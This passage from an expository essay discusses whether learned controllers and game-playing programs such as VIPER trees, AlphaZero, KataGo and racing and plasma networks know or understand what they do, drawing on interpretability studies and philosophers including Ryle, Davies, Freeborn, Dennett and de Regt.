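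The original network didn't make this mistake, so the tree was not an exact copy. But the researchers could not tell whether the network made others. For some purposes, having a proof about the controller is more useful than copying the network exactly.

The proof needed an exact model of how the ball moves, which Bastani and colleagues did not have for the original Pong, so they could not prove that their 769-node tree always wins. They could only check how far the measurements would have to change before the tree chose a different action. This check took under three seconds per situation. A similar check on a network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four cases and had not finished after an hour in the fifth.

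A perfect score on the pole task also did not imply stability. The network and the tree both kept the pole up, but neither reliably brought it back to rest. To get a stable tree, the researchers copied a conventional controller they had calculated from the equations of the cart and pole. If people cannot model a plant, they cannot calculate such a controller for it. They could still extract a tree from a learned controller, but they would have to judge it by trials.

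### Following a tree and understanding it

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes being able to trace a decision from being able to work through a policy oneself. A person can always trace the tests that led a VIPER tree to an action, but can't work through a deep tree. The 769-node Pong tree contains 384 tests. If it were well balanced, each decision would need only about nine of them, so understanding what the tree does overall is harder than following one decision.

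Some of that size may be unnecessary. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not have the best tradeoff between size and performance. A tree for this task therefore needs at most 769 nodes. That limit applies only to trees, and equations or programs might be shorter still. Hein and colleagues found short equations for pole balancing by searching for them without copying a network.

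The Pong tree is readable partly because people also prepared its inputs. The network used the raw image, while the tree received seven numbers for the ball and paddle that the researchers had extracted from it. The tree therefore shows how to choose moves once the ball has been found, but not how the network finds it. This hardly matters for Pong, because people already have the concepts of a ball and its speed, but choosing what the tree should test may be the hard part for a process that nobody understands.

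### A chess ending with every answer known

Chess endgame tables separate finding an answer from learning from it. A table gives the outcome and the best moves for every position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a program lists the checkmate positions, then works backwards, adding positions from which a player can force one of those, until it finds no more. The program does not learn by trial and error, and the table contains no mistakes or hidden reasoning.

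In 1983 Ken Thompson computed the endgame table for a king and two bishops against a king and knight. Chess theory had long held that the defender could draw by reaching a particular fortress near a corner. The table showed that the bishops generally win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a programmer's note that draws on a book by the grandmaster John Nunn, gives the longest win as 66 moves. The attacker needs several moves to force the defender out of the fortress, and then has to stop the defender from building another in a different corner.

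John Roycroft, a British expert on chess endings, tried to master this ending by studying the table, and only partly succeeded. The table gave him every correct move, but five pieces on 64 squares can stand in about a billion arrangements, before removing duplicates and illegal positions, which is far too many to memorise. The table also doesn't explain why one move wins and another lets the defender escape.

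Donald Michie, whose BOXES program used a table to balance a pole, used the term "human window" for the range of strategies that people can both remember and carry out. In chess, a table of every position takes far too much memory, and working out every move from the rules takes far too much calculation. A usable strategy has to lie between these extremes, with a manageable number of ideas and a manageable amount of work to apply them. Even a short program that generates the whole table would not help Roycroft at the board, because running it in his head would take too much calculation.

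The table still helped people who used it in a more limited way. At the Linares tournament in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman stopped play overnight in a position that could lead to this ending. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won. Speelman had written in 1981 that the fortress was "probably a draw". Timman's task was much smaller than Roycroft's, because he had one likely ending to prepare for and other people had already turned parts of the table into analysis. The same article says that such databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play.

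### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

Unlike an endgame table, AlphaZero's network has to rely on regularities of some kind. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find regularities that people did not know and teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

They looked for sets of weights that, like a probe, turn the activity of one layer into a single reading. An ordinary probe needs human labels, but they instead used the ratings AlphaZero gives possible continuations when it searches for a move. The reading had to be higher at each step of a preferred continuation than at the same step of a worse one, or lower for plans that work by preventing something. They also minimized the total size of the weights, which tends to set most of them to zero.

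The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games and selected those where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such a disagreement suggests that playing the position well requires something AlphaZero learned late in training.

Many of the resulting candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

- *Teachability*: They took a weaker version of AlphaZero from earlier in training, which agreed with the final version's first choice less than 20% of the time. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
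- *Novelty*: They checked whether patterns in the network's activity during AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from human grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

In the first filter, students that trained on positions illustrating a concept improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The first group also improved more on random test positions, so the selected positions may have been better teaching material in general, as well as containing a particular concept.

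The second filter measures novelty only indirectly. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, the program's own games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, which suggests that the program's games contain something the human games don't. But the comparison covers only what appears in games, as the network represents them, and a grandmaster might know an idea but rarely have the chance to play it.

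### Four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions. Each tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

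| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The gains were 42, 25, 17 and 9 percentage points. The paper gives the last as 6, which would be right if the final test also had 16 puzzles. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

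Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one measurement, though, the standard error must be at least 0.3, because the published results are eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The improvement probably isn't just chance, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

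The cause of the improvement is also uncertain because the study had no control group. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or only that these puzzles had strange answers, and so started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers made that comparison for the student networks, but they had only four grandmasters and limited time with them. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

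One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. A grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke an attack by a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the black king, and several moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

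A strong player can follow this explanation and check it. It is much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, which would apply to many good chess moves, and they warn that their description may not capture it fully. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, without being given any such description.

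The players learned from examples, much as Polanyi's pupil learns a skill from a teacher. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero than that anyone can put its skill into words.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from programs. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with some moves that went against Go tradition. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move, move 37 of the second game. From 2017 players could study with free programs of similar strength.

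*Computers and chess masters* summarises several studies of what happened next. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved more. The best evidence that the programs caused this is that Korean players who had no access to them during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

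*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a 2023 finding by Minkyu Shin and colleagues that human games from 2018 to 2021 had better moves and much more innovative openings. They also found that novelty was associated with better decisions once the programs were available.

This could still be copying, because a move that no person has played before counts as new even if the player memorised it from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program, and suggests that players copy the program's solutions and pass them on. In positions they have studied, players would choose the same moves whether they understood them or only copied them. Researchers should therefore look for evidence of understanding when an opponent plays something unexpected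 and the player has to work out whether the program's idea still applies.

One advantage of the Go results over the grandmaster experiment is that they come from ordinary competitive games and include a comparison group of players in the army. But it is even harder to tell from them what the players learned.

### What an opaque model can give people

The philosopher Paul Humphreys was pessimistic about how well people can follow what such systems do. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes his definition of essential opacity, by which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements of the process that matter to knowledge. Humphreys later applied the idea to the internal representations of networks, which the computer builds itself and spreads over many neurons. He thought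 such methods push people away from the centre of science.

Humphreys's definition of opacity requires that it be impossible to know fully how a system works, and failed attempts to translate a skill into rules rarely establish that. The Sokoban network looked opaque until researchers worked out how its channels build a plan. Ratti also argues that Humphreys overlooks other parts of the work that scientists still control. In Ratti's view, scientists gain control over a tool as its results respond better to the standards of the field and as they can better trace how it produced those results. Extracting a decision tree from a network can help with this tracing, even if some of the network remains obscure.

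David Weinberger, a writer on technology, welcomed some of what worried Humphreys. Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, quotes his argument that a machine's justification may be "alien" to people without being wrong. Since Plato, philosophers have often held that knowing something requires being able to justify it. Weinberger suggests that people who rely on models whose workings they cannot follow may have a new type of knowledge that is impossible to justify in this way. If they refused to use it, they would have to do without some truths.

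Weinberger's argument conflates justifying reliance on a controller with justifying each of its actions. People can justify relying on a controller by testing it many times, or sometimes by proving that it works. The proof that the repaired Pong tree never loses, for example, is an excellent reason to trust it, but a person could check that proof without knowing the purpose of any particular test in the tree. People would still lack a justification for each action in terms of how the process works.

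Track records also have limits, as the Humvee at the bridge showed. Clark also describes a bail assessment system that learned racial bias from earlier human decisions, so its success at reproducing those decisions was no reason to trust it.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) disputes the assumption that people must understand a model before it can help them understand the world. She starts with a simpler case than neural networks, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of people live on a grid, and a person moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of their neighbours are of the other type. The grid ends up segregated, even though everyone would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

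Anyone can follow this model, and Schelling first ran it with coins on a board. But at first it showed only how segregation could happen. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers needed evidence that such preferences influence where people actually move, and they got limited evidence only years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty." Nobody needs to know which programming language a version of the model uses to understand segregation with the model. She concludes that a weak link between a model and the phenomenon hinders understanding more than the model's opacity does.

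Sullivan's argument fits the learned model of planetary orbits well. The model predicted positions accurately, but there was no good reason to think that its internal rules corresponded to gravity. Her argument fits the chess endings less well. The table for two bishops against a knight has no link uncertainty, because its positions and moves are the ones that occur in the game. Roycroft still had trouble learning from it, which shows that a perfect link is not enough when the model gives only answers. Sullivan was writing about scientific models, though, and she accepts that their inner workings matter for some questions.

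Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, argues that when a network has correctly predicted an event, people need three things to understand why it happened. They need a correct explanation, they must accept it with good reason, and they must be able to use it, for example to work out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. The network can directly provide this understanding only if it contains an explanation. Even with good evidence that the predictions are accurate, scientists usually don't know whether it does, so they can't accept the explanation or use it.

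According to Beisbart, people can still use opaque networks in a longer investigation, to find information that helps them build their own explanation. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from using "provide understanding" both for this indirect help and for giving understanding directly.

The controller that stretched the plasma in the simulated EAST tokamak could help in such an investigation. Nobody has extracted an explanation from its policy, but its unexpected behaviour led its designers to a hypothesis about why a taller plasma leaves the wall more easily. If an experiment confirmed the hypothesis, physicists would have an explanation they could state, check and apply to other machines, even if they still could not interpret the network.

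## The case that skilled control is a kind of understanding

The EAST network stretched the plasma without having an explanation of why a taller plasma leaves the wall more easily. If one is ever found, it will come from physicists. On some philosophical views, such a controller can still know something, or even understand it, though these views differ on how much has to happen inside the controller.

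### Knowledge without reasons

Not every true belief is knowledge, because some are lucky guesses. Reliabilists say that to be knowledge, a belief has to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, but that the believer doesn't need to know anything about the process. Alvin Goldman gave the best-known version of this view in 1979, as an account of justified belief. Internalists say the believer also needs reasons they could bring to mind.

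A 1990 example from Keith Lehrer shows where the two views disagree. A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and makes him believe the result, so his beliefs about the temperature are nearly always true. He has never checked them and doesn't know where they come from. A simple reliabilist has to say that Truetemp knows the temperature. Lehrer thought he didn't, because he had no reason to trust these beliefs.

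The engine controller with the stored number *z* is similar. Under any steady load, *z* settles at a matching value, which a reliabilist could count as knowing the load. But nothing in the controller gives a reason to trust *z*. If the speed sensor broke and always showed a low speed, *z* would keep falling and the controller would drive the engine harder and harder. An engineer who saw the same readings might suspect that the sensor was broken.

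Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. In ordinary games, KataGo is excellent at judging whether a group of stones is safe, but it is terrible at this against an opponent who builds rings. A reliabilist has to say which range of games matters before saying whether KataGo knows that a group is safe. Reliabilists face the same difficulty with people, and call it the generality problem.

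The philosopher Ernest Sosa accommodated both views by distinguishing animal knowledge, which requires a true belief that results from competence, from reflective knowledge, which also requires some grasp of that competence. Chuma and colleagues use this distinction to conjecture that results passed only among machines amount to animal knowledge at most. Their conjecture leaves open whether a machine can have even that.

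### Whether a controller has beliefs

These views all concern beliefs, but a controller's output is not a belief. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* distinguishes representations that aim to match the world from rules and instructions, which a system follows to bring about a more useful state. A coil voltage is an instruction in this sense. If the plasma fails to move, the command was ineffective, but it wasn't false. A controller can therefore be very reliable, in the sense that it usually succeeds, without having any true beliefs.

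It is better to look inside the controller, where *z* can at least match or fail to match the world. After the load changes, *z* is wrong until it adjusts. The route that researchers decoded from the Sokoban network can be wrong in the same way.

Even so, a belief can normally serve many different goals. The philosopher Gareth Evans compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The man can use his belief to avoid the food, warn a friend or murder a neighbour, depending on what he wants, while the rat's state only keeps it away from the food. Similarly, an engineer who believes that the load has tripled can open the valve, order a bigger engine or send the customer a larger bill, but *z* only changes the push. A controller that could use the same stored quantity to pursue many different goals would have something closer to a belief.

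### Knowing how without knowing facts

Perhaps a skilled controller doesn't need beliefs. Gilbert Ryle argued that people can act intelligently without first considering a rule or thinking about any facts. Considering is itself something people can do well or badly. A chess player might, for example, consider a maxim that has nothing to do with the position. If considering a rule well required first considering another rule, that rule would require a third, and the player would never move. Ryle concluded that knowing how is a disposition to perform well.

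Ryle's view seems to support crediting a skilled machine with intelligence even if it has no language, but he didn't think performing well was enough. He denied intelligence to a clock that keeps good time and to a circus seal that performs its tricks flawlessly. He thought a skilful person is ready to detect and correct lapses and to improve on successes, so that each performance can change the next.

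The racing network meets only half of that standard. It corrects the drone's path throughout the flight, but its weights are fixed, so if a correction works badly, it will make the same one in the same situation next time. BOXES was a far simpler program, but it comes closer to what Ryle had in mind because it kept revising its records as it balanced the pole.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is knowledge of a fact. To know how to swim, they argued, is to know of some way that it is a way for you to swim. They thought Ryle's regress never starts, because people use facts without contemplating them first. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door turns it without thinking about that fact first. They also argued that knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it, since a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play.

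A beginner at the pool can learn from an instructor that a certain stroke is a way to swim and still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson said that people can think of the same fact in more than one way, and that the beginner lacks the swimmer's practical way of thinking of it. Critics have objected that this "practical" way of thinking is only another name for the skill that needed explaining.

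If Stanley and Williamson are right, the machine's lack of sentences doesn't rule it out, because people can know facts they never put into words. But the machine would need some state with the content that flying like this gets the drone through the gate, which raises the question of belief again. Ryle's view avoids that question, but it makes the frozen network look rather like the seal.

### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

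In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a middle ground between having a rule written down and merely behaving as if one had it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains Davies's account and argues that language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, can meet a version of it.

Davies needed a middle position because the same behaviour usually fits several rules. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may be using the ears or the shape of the pupils. W. V. Quine had raised the same problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. If many sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, some further fact has to determine which set guides the speaker.

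Davies set three conditions:

- *Content*: the inputs and outputs stand for something, so that they can form a meaningful pattern.
- *A common cause*: a single component inside the system is at work in all the performances that fit the pattern.
- *Structure*: the inputs that belong to the pattern share some physical property, which brings that component into play.

Suppose a network completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If one component handles every sentence about the tower, changing it should change all those answers but not the answers about the gate. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, a change would affect only one sentence. Experimenters can therefore answer Quine's question by making such changes, at least for machines.

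Davies thought that typical neural networks fail the third condition. They represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may share no property that triggers the same component. Applied strictly, the condition puts a network that handles new sentences well in the same class as a list of memorised sentences, which is hard to accept. Budding relaxes the condition. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and she argues that this similarity is enough if it leads the network to process the inputs in the same way.

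Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed the weights in one layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. When that city was Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The edits usually carried over to rephrased sentences and left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if they had changed a common cause of those sentences. But neither result was perfect, and Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model had stored the fact, or whether it stored it in one place. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and sets aside the dispute over whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge.

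The third condition should be easier for controllers to meet than for language models. The position of the next gate reaches the racing network through the same few inputs, whatever the drone is doing. The second condition is the difficult one, because watching the drone fly can't show whether one component produces every turn towards a gate or dozens of components each handle a few kinds of turn.

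Very simple devices can meet all three conditions. Suppose an amplifier controls the reaction vessel by multiplying the deviation by −0.7. Turning its one dial to −0.9 changes every correction, whereas changing an entry in the BOXES table changes the push in only one box. By these conditions, the amplifier has tacit knowledge of the rule for correcting the temperature, and the table doesn't. The distinction is sensible, but the conditions are weak, because the amplifier meets them without knowing why the rule works or how fast deviations grow in this vessel.

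A common cause may also implement a rule that is slightly wrong. If David Wu is right, KataGo uses the same running total to count the liberties of ordinary groups and of rings, and the count is wrong for rings. KataGo would then be tacitly following a slightly incorrect rule for counting liberties.

In a plant that nobody can model, researchers might find a component behind a family of actions but have no word for what those actions have in common. Davies doesn't require the component to have a meaning that people can state. Budding adds that whether people can describe it depends partly on their vocabulary, since a structure that makes no sense in everyday terms may have a good technical description.

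### Freeborn's account of understanding

Davies gave conditions for knowing a rule, and in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* the philosopher David Freeborn gives conditions for understanding, meant to apply to machines as well as people. On his account, understanding is always of a particular property of a particular target. The system needs an internal model that is good enough for the purpose and tracks the property without memorising cases. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, must connect the parts of the model to the target. The system must also be able to use the model to derive roughly correct predictions about the property.

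The links have to belong to the working machine. For a drone, they would include the sensors and the software that turns camera images into gate positions. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards may be evidence of what the network understands, but it doesn't count as a link because the network can't use it.

Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could use his tables to tell where Mars had been and estimate its position between two observations. Kepler could derive the same positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. Freeborn measures the degree by how far the model compresses the regularities and by how many kinds of irrelevant change leave its predictions accurate.

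Freeborn's clearest example is a network that learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 110 and 5 the answer is 2, because 115 is 2 more than 113. He trained a small network on a random 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got almost all the training pairs right but still failed on the others, as a network that memorises would. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply until it was nearly perfect.

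Freeborn looked at the scores the network gave to each possible answer. If it had learned the rule, its scores should depend only on the sum, so it should give the same scores for 110 and 5 as for 100 and 15. He broke the table of scores down into waves of different frequencies. The trained network's scores were concentrated on a few frequencies, which is all a table that follows a simple rule needs, whereas a list of unrelated cases needs a wide spread.

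Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out that a similar network does the sum by combining rotations. If a dial has 113 marks numbered from 0, turning it 110 marks from 0 and then another 5 takes it past 0 to 2, which gives the remainder without any division.

Freeborn recognises that the example is a favourable one. The task has a simple rule that the network can represent, and training included a penalty on large weights, without which the network would have kept memorising. He expects most networks to learn patchworks of local rules instead. These are easier to find because training improves a network in small steps, and once a patchwork scores well, there is little pressure to replace it with something more unified. He cites a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works for certain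 kinds of numbers.

This hypothesis affects how to test a controller. If one principle produces all of a drone's turns, a good turn at low speed is some evidence that the drone will turn well at high speed. If separate fragments produce them, a good turn at low speed is very little evidence of that, so each range of speeds needs its own test.

On this account, understanding can be fragmentary. Freeborn distinguishes symbolic understanding, which its holder can express in equations or words, from tacit understanding. A physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations because something in the physicist's brain has captured how balls move. This tacit understanding is limited and would probably fail for a ball thrown on the moon. Freeborn suspects that most human understanding is like this, so he sees no reason to deny that a network understands because it has the same kind of limits.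 People who reserve "understanding" for what its holder can state will disagree, but they must then explain what the physicist lacks before writing down any equations.

### From prediction to control

Freeborn's scheme allows a machine's output to be an action, but all four of his worked examples are about predicting or representing something, and a controller's job is different. Two controllers for the reaction vessel show why that matters. The first is the engineer's formula, *a* = −0.7 × *s*, which halves the deviation *s* every minute. The second keeps an estimate *g* of the growth factor, the 1.2 by which this vessel multiplies an uncorrected deviation each minute, and uses it to choose the correction:

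*a* = (0.5 − *g*) × *s*

After each minute it revises the estimate from what has just happened:

*g* = (next *s* − *a*) / *s*

If a deviation of 8 becomes 4 after a correction of −5.6, then *g* = 9.6 / 8 = 1.2, and the next correction is again −0.7 times the deviation. The two controllers make the same corrections as long as the vessel stays the same.

Suppose the growth factor rises to 1.8. Under the first controller, a deviation of 8 becomes 8.8, then 9.7, and keeps growing. The second also lets it reach 8.8, but then updates its estimate to 1.8, and its next correction reduces the deviation to 4.4. By Freeborn's conditions, the second controller understands, to a very small degree, how fast deviations grow, while the first doesn't, although it worked just as well before the change. One could say that the first understands which correction to make in the original vessel, since that is also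 a property of the vessel. So whether a controller understands a process depends heavily on which property one asks about.

The design of many learned controllers makes this more awkward. Subbotin and colleagues, for example, discarded the critic, which predicts future reward, and used only the actor to control the real plasma. Freeborn considers the system as people use it, so the critic, the part that most obviously made predictions, no longer counts. The actor may still contain predictions, but someone would have to find them. A controller trained by Q-learning keeps its predictions because it compares them to choose each action.

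A controller also has to predict the effects of its own actions, which a passive observer doesn't need to do. Suppose a plant's records show the cooling running hardest when the vessel is hottest, because the operators turned it up whenever the temperature rose. A program that only forecasts temperatures can treat heavy cooling as a sign of heat. A controller that relied on the same correlation might turn the cooling off to make the vessel colder. It needs to predict what happens when it changes the cooling, whatever the reason for the change. Freeborn calls a model that supports such predictions causal understanding, and leaves it for later work. A controller trained by trial and error has some advantage here, because it learns from the results of its own actions.

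### Competence and real patterns

Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for skill that doesn't depend on understanding. One of his examples was the lift, where automatic controllers replaced human operators without understanding anything about floors or passengers. The engineers who designed those controllers did understand what they had to do and why. Another example was termites, which build impressive mounds without an architect. The termites don't understand what they are building, and evolution shaped their behaviour with no understanding involved. A policy learned by trial and error is more like the mound than the lift, because its engineers designed the learning process and not the policy.

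Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many competences working together, so he would not have looked for a point at which understanding is added to skill. He would have asked how much the controller can do, and how flexibly.

He took a similar view of belief, arguing that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to something if doing so picks out a real pattern in its behaviour, one that lets us predict it with much less effort than tracking every detail would take. He once reported a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program's code stated this, but the description was accurate and useful to an opponent.

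Working out the racing network's next command by hand takes thousands of multiplications. Someone who assumes that the drone is trying to reach the next gate, and that it believes the gate is on its left, can predict much of its path in a moment. The same approach also works for cases nobody has tried, such as a gate being moved during the race. But saying that a Watt governor believes the engine is too fast and wants to slow it down predicts nothing that one couldn't see from the linkage.

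That difference in usefulness matters because Virgo and colleagues showed that an observer can attribute beliefs to any good regulator, even a doorstop. Dennett's test is stricter if we require the attribution to be useful. It was useful for the Sokoban network, whose early walks in circles looked like a way of gaining time to plan and mostly disappeared when researchers gave it that time.

But with this test, we judge a controller only by its outward behavior when deciding whether it is reasonable to treat it as having beliefs. A critic can accept that judgment and still ask whether anything inside the controller counts as a belief.

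### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent. Its programmers store every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

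A control version of Block's machine would be a program that looks up motor commands in the drone's table, after someone had filled in the right ones for each of its 10²⁴ boxes. A smaller table of this kind already exists for the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight. It contains no mistakes, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the ending. A table that BOXES filled in by trial and error is a purer case than Block's, because no programmer need have understood why its entries are right.

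Block's machine is a good objection to judging by performance alone, but neither Davies nor Freeborn does that. In a lookup table each answer has a separate cause, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. The table also grows with the number of cases, whereas a model that has captured a regularity can cover new cases without growing. In practice, size alone is enough to identify a table. At one byte per motor command, the drone's table would fill four trillion one-terabyte discs. A drone that flies well in a wide range of situations with only a small computer must be using regularities of some kind, so in the real world performance is still useful evidence.

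It is less clear how to measure the compression. A complete table of answers for the adding task takes about 87,000 bits, just under 7 bits for each of the 12,769 answers. The network that learned the task has roughly 400,000 weights, which take up about 150 times as much space. The network compresses the task only in the sense that a simple rule governs what its weights do together, and showing this required analysing the network. Freeborn therefore uses a system's effective description length rather than its size on disc.

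The endgame table raises the opposite problem. It is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the rules of chess, so it would qualify if a short description were enough for understanding. The compression has to be in the machine that makes the moves, and the table only stores the results.

Suppose a very fast machine kept no table and ran the short program before every move. It would contain an exact model of the game, work out each answer from it, and play the ending perfectly from any position. It would meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding which moves win. But it still couldn't produce anything that would help John Roycroft remember how to drive a king out of the fortress.

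## The case that understanding requires more

A machine that played the two-bishops ending perfectly couldn't tell John Roycroft why its moves won. Some philosophers think understanding requires the ability to explain, so they would deny that the machine understood the ending. Others require that a system's symbols mean something to it, that it can give reasons and respond to them, or that it is conscious. A controller could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

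### Explaining why

In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills described understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose the temperature in a reaction vessel runs away because the reaction produces heat faster than the walls lose it. On Hills's account, a person who understands why this happens can, in the right circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
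- infer from the excess heat that the temperature will run away
- make the corresponding inference in a similar case, such as a vessel with thicker walls
- identify the excess heat as the reason when they know only that the temperature ran away
- identify the reason in a similar case

Hills called this cognitive control, meaning control over reasons and conclusions, not over the vessel. A person who has only memorised the explanation can repeat it but will probably fail on similar cases.

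The racing network lacks two of Hills's six abilities, following an explanation and giving one, because it can only output motor commands. The other four don't obviously need words, and the vessel controller that keeps an estimate of the growth factor has primitive versions of them. It uses the estimate to predict how a deviation will develop, updates the prediction when the factor changes, and infers the factor from each result. But it attributes every result to the growth factor, so it would revise its estimate even if a faulty thermometer had exaggerated the deviation.

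Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, thinks that scientific understanding also requires a theory. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, quotes two criteria from his 2017 book. The first is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and is based on a theory they find intelligible. The second is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of flying molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder.

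Whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends on the skills of the people using it. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), de Regt traces his interest to a 1920s dispute about quantum mechanics. Erwin Schrödinger found Werner Heisenberg's abstract version of the theory unintelligible because it gave no picture of an atom. De Regt developed his own test of intelligibility from a definition in one of Heisenberg's papers, and that definition doesn't require a picture.

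De Regt argued in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that the theory need not be true either. Chemists in the eighteenth century explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. De Regt holds that they still had some understanding of burning, though less than the oxygen theory later gave, and he admits that this is provocative. By the same standard, the network that predicted planetary orbits did not understand them, because its predictions did not come from a theory, even though they were far more accurate than any that chemists made using phlogiston.

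The plasma controllers fail this demand too, because the physicists who wrote the simulators have the theory of plasmas and the controllers don't. It is less clear how much theory a controller would need. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's book, points out that he accepts loosely defined principles as sufficient in psychology and sociology. By that standard, the Sokoban network's rules about where a pushed box ends up might count as a small theory. The requirement to avoid exact calculation is also hard to apply to a network, because everything a network does is calculation.

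### What-if questions without words

Barman and colleagues propose a test that leaves out the theory. Its questions cover what is the case, why it is the case, and what would happen if things were different. They note that teachers also judge students by their answers, not by inspecting their brains. A reviewer suggested that the what-if questions would be enough, but they kept the others so that partial abilities would earn some credit. They added that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions too.

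That assumption is doubtful for machines that control things. KataGo deals with what-if questions whenever it chooses a move, because it works out what would follow from many moves it doesn't play, but it can't answer a why-question. An experimenter can also put what-if questions to an agent without language, using either-or goals like the ones Richens and colleagues designed. So a system can anticipate the consequences of changes, as Hills and de Regt both want, without being able to explain anything.

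Such systems usually lack range. An engineer who knows the theory of heat can predict what would happen in a vessel of a new shape or with a different coolant. The vessel controller can handle changes in only one number, and KataGo's search can handle only moves that the rules of Go allow.

De Regt isn't fully convinced by the test he helped to design. He told Brain Inspired that he still hesitates to call a machine's performance real understanding, partly because the test drops his requirement for a theory. He left open whether networks might contain theories of some sort, and mentioned Boge's stand-ins for concepts as a possible model. Newman (2012) had earlier objected, in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, that accounts of this type explain how to recognise understanding but not what it is.

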